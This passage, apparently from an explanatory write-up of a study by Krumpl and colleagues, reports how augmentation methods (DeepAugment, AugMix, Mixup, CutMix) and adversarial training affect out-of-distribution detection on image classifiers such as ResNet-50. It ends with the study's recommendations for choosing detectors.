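| Adversarial training, budget of 3 | 62.9% | 79.9% |

The budget limits how much an attack can change an image. A budget of zero allows no change, so the first row is equivalent to standard training.

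DeepAugment with AugMix, which greatly improves accuracy on corrupted images, left the detection of unfamiliar images almost unchanged. Mixup and CutMix harmed detection more, even though they raise accuracy on clean images. Krumpl and colleagues link this to the network's internal features becoming more compressed, so that the features of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

Adversarial training is the only adaptive method in the table, and detection worsened as its budget grew. Clean accuracy also fell, so the cause could be a generally weaker classifier. The study does not include AdA or AugMax, and their effect on detection remains unknown.

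Across all 56 networks, detection improved as clean accuracy rose to the level of standard training, then declined very slightly beyond it. Which detector was paired with which network explained 21% of the variation in scores, far more than the network or the detector did alone. Several leading detectors performed best, or nearly so, on the standard ResNet-50, so they may lose accuracy after any change of augmentation, fixed or adaptive. Krumpl and colleagues recommend either using detectors based on distances or statistics of the network's internal features, or comparing detectors again on the newly trained network.
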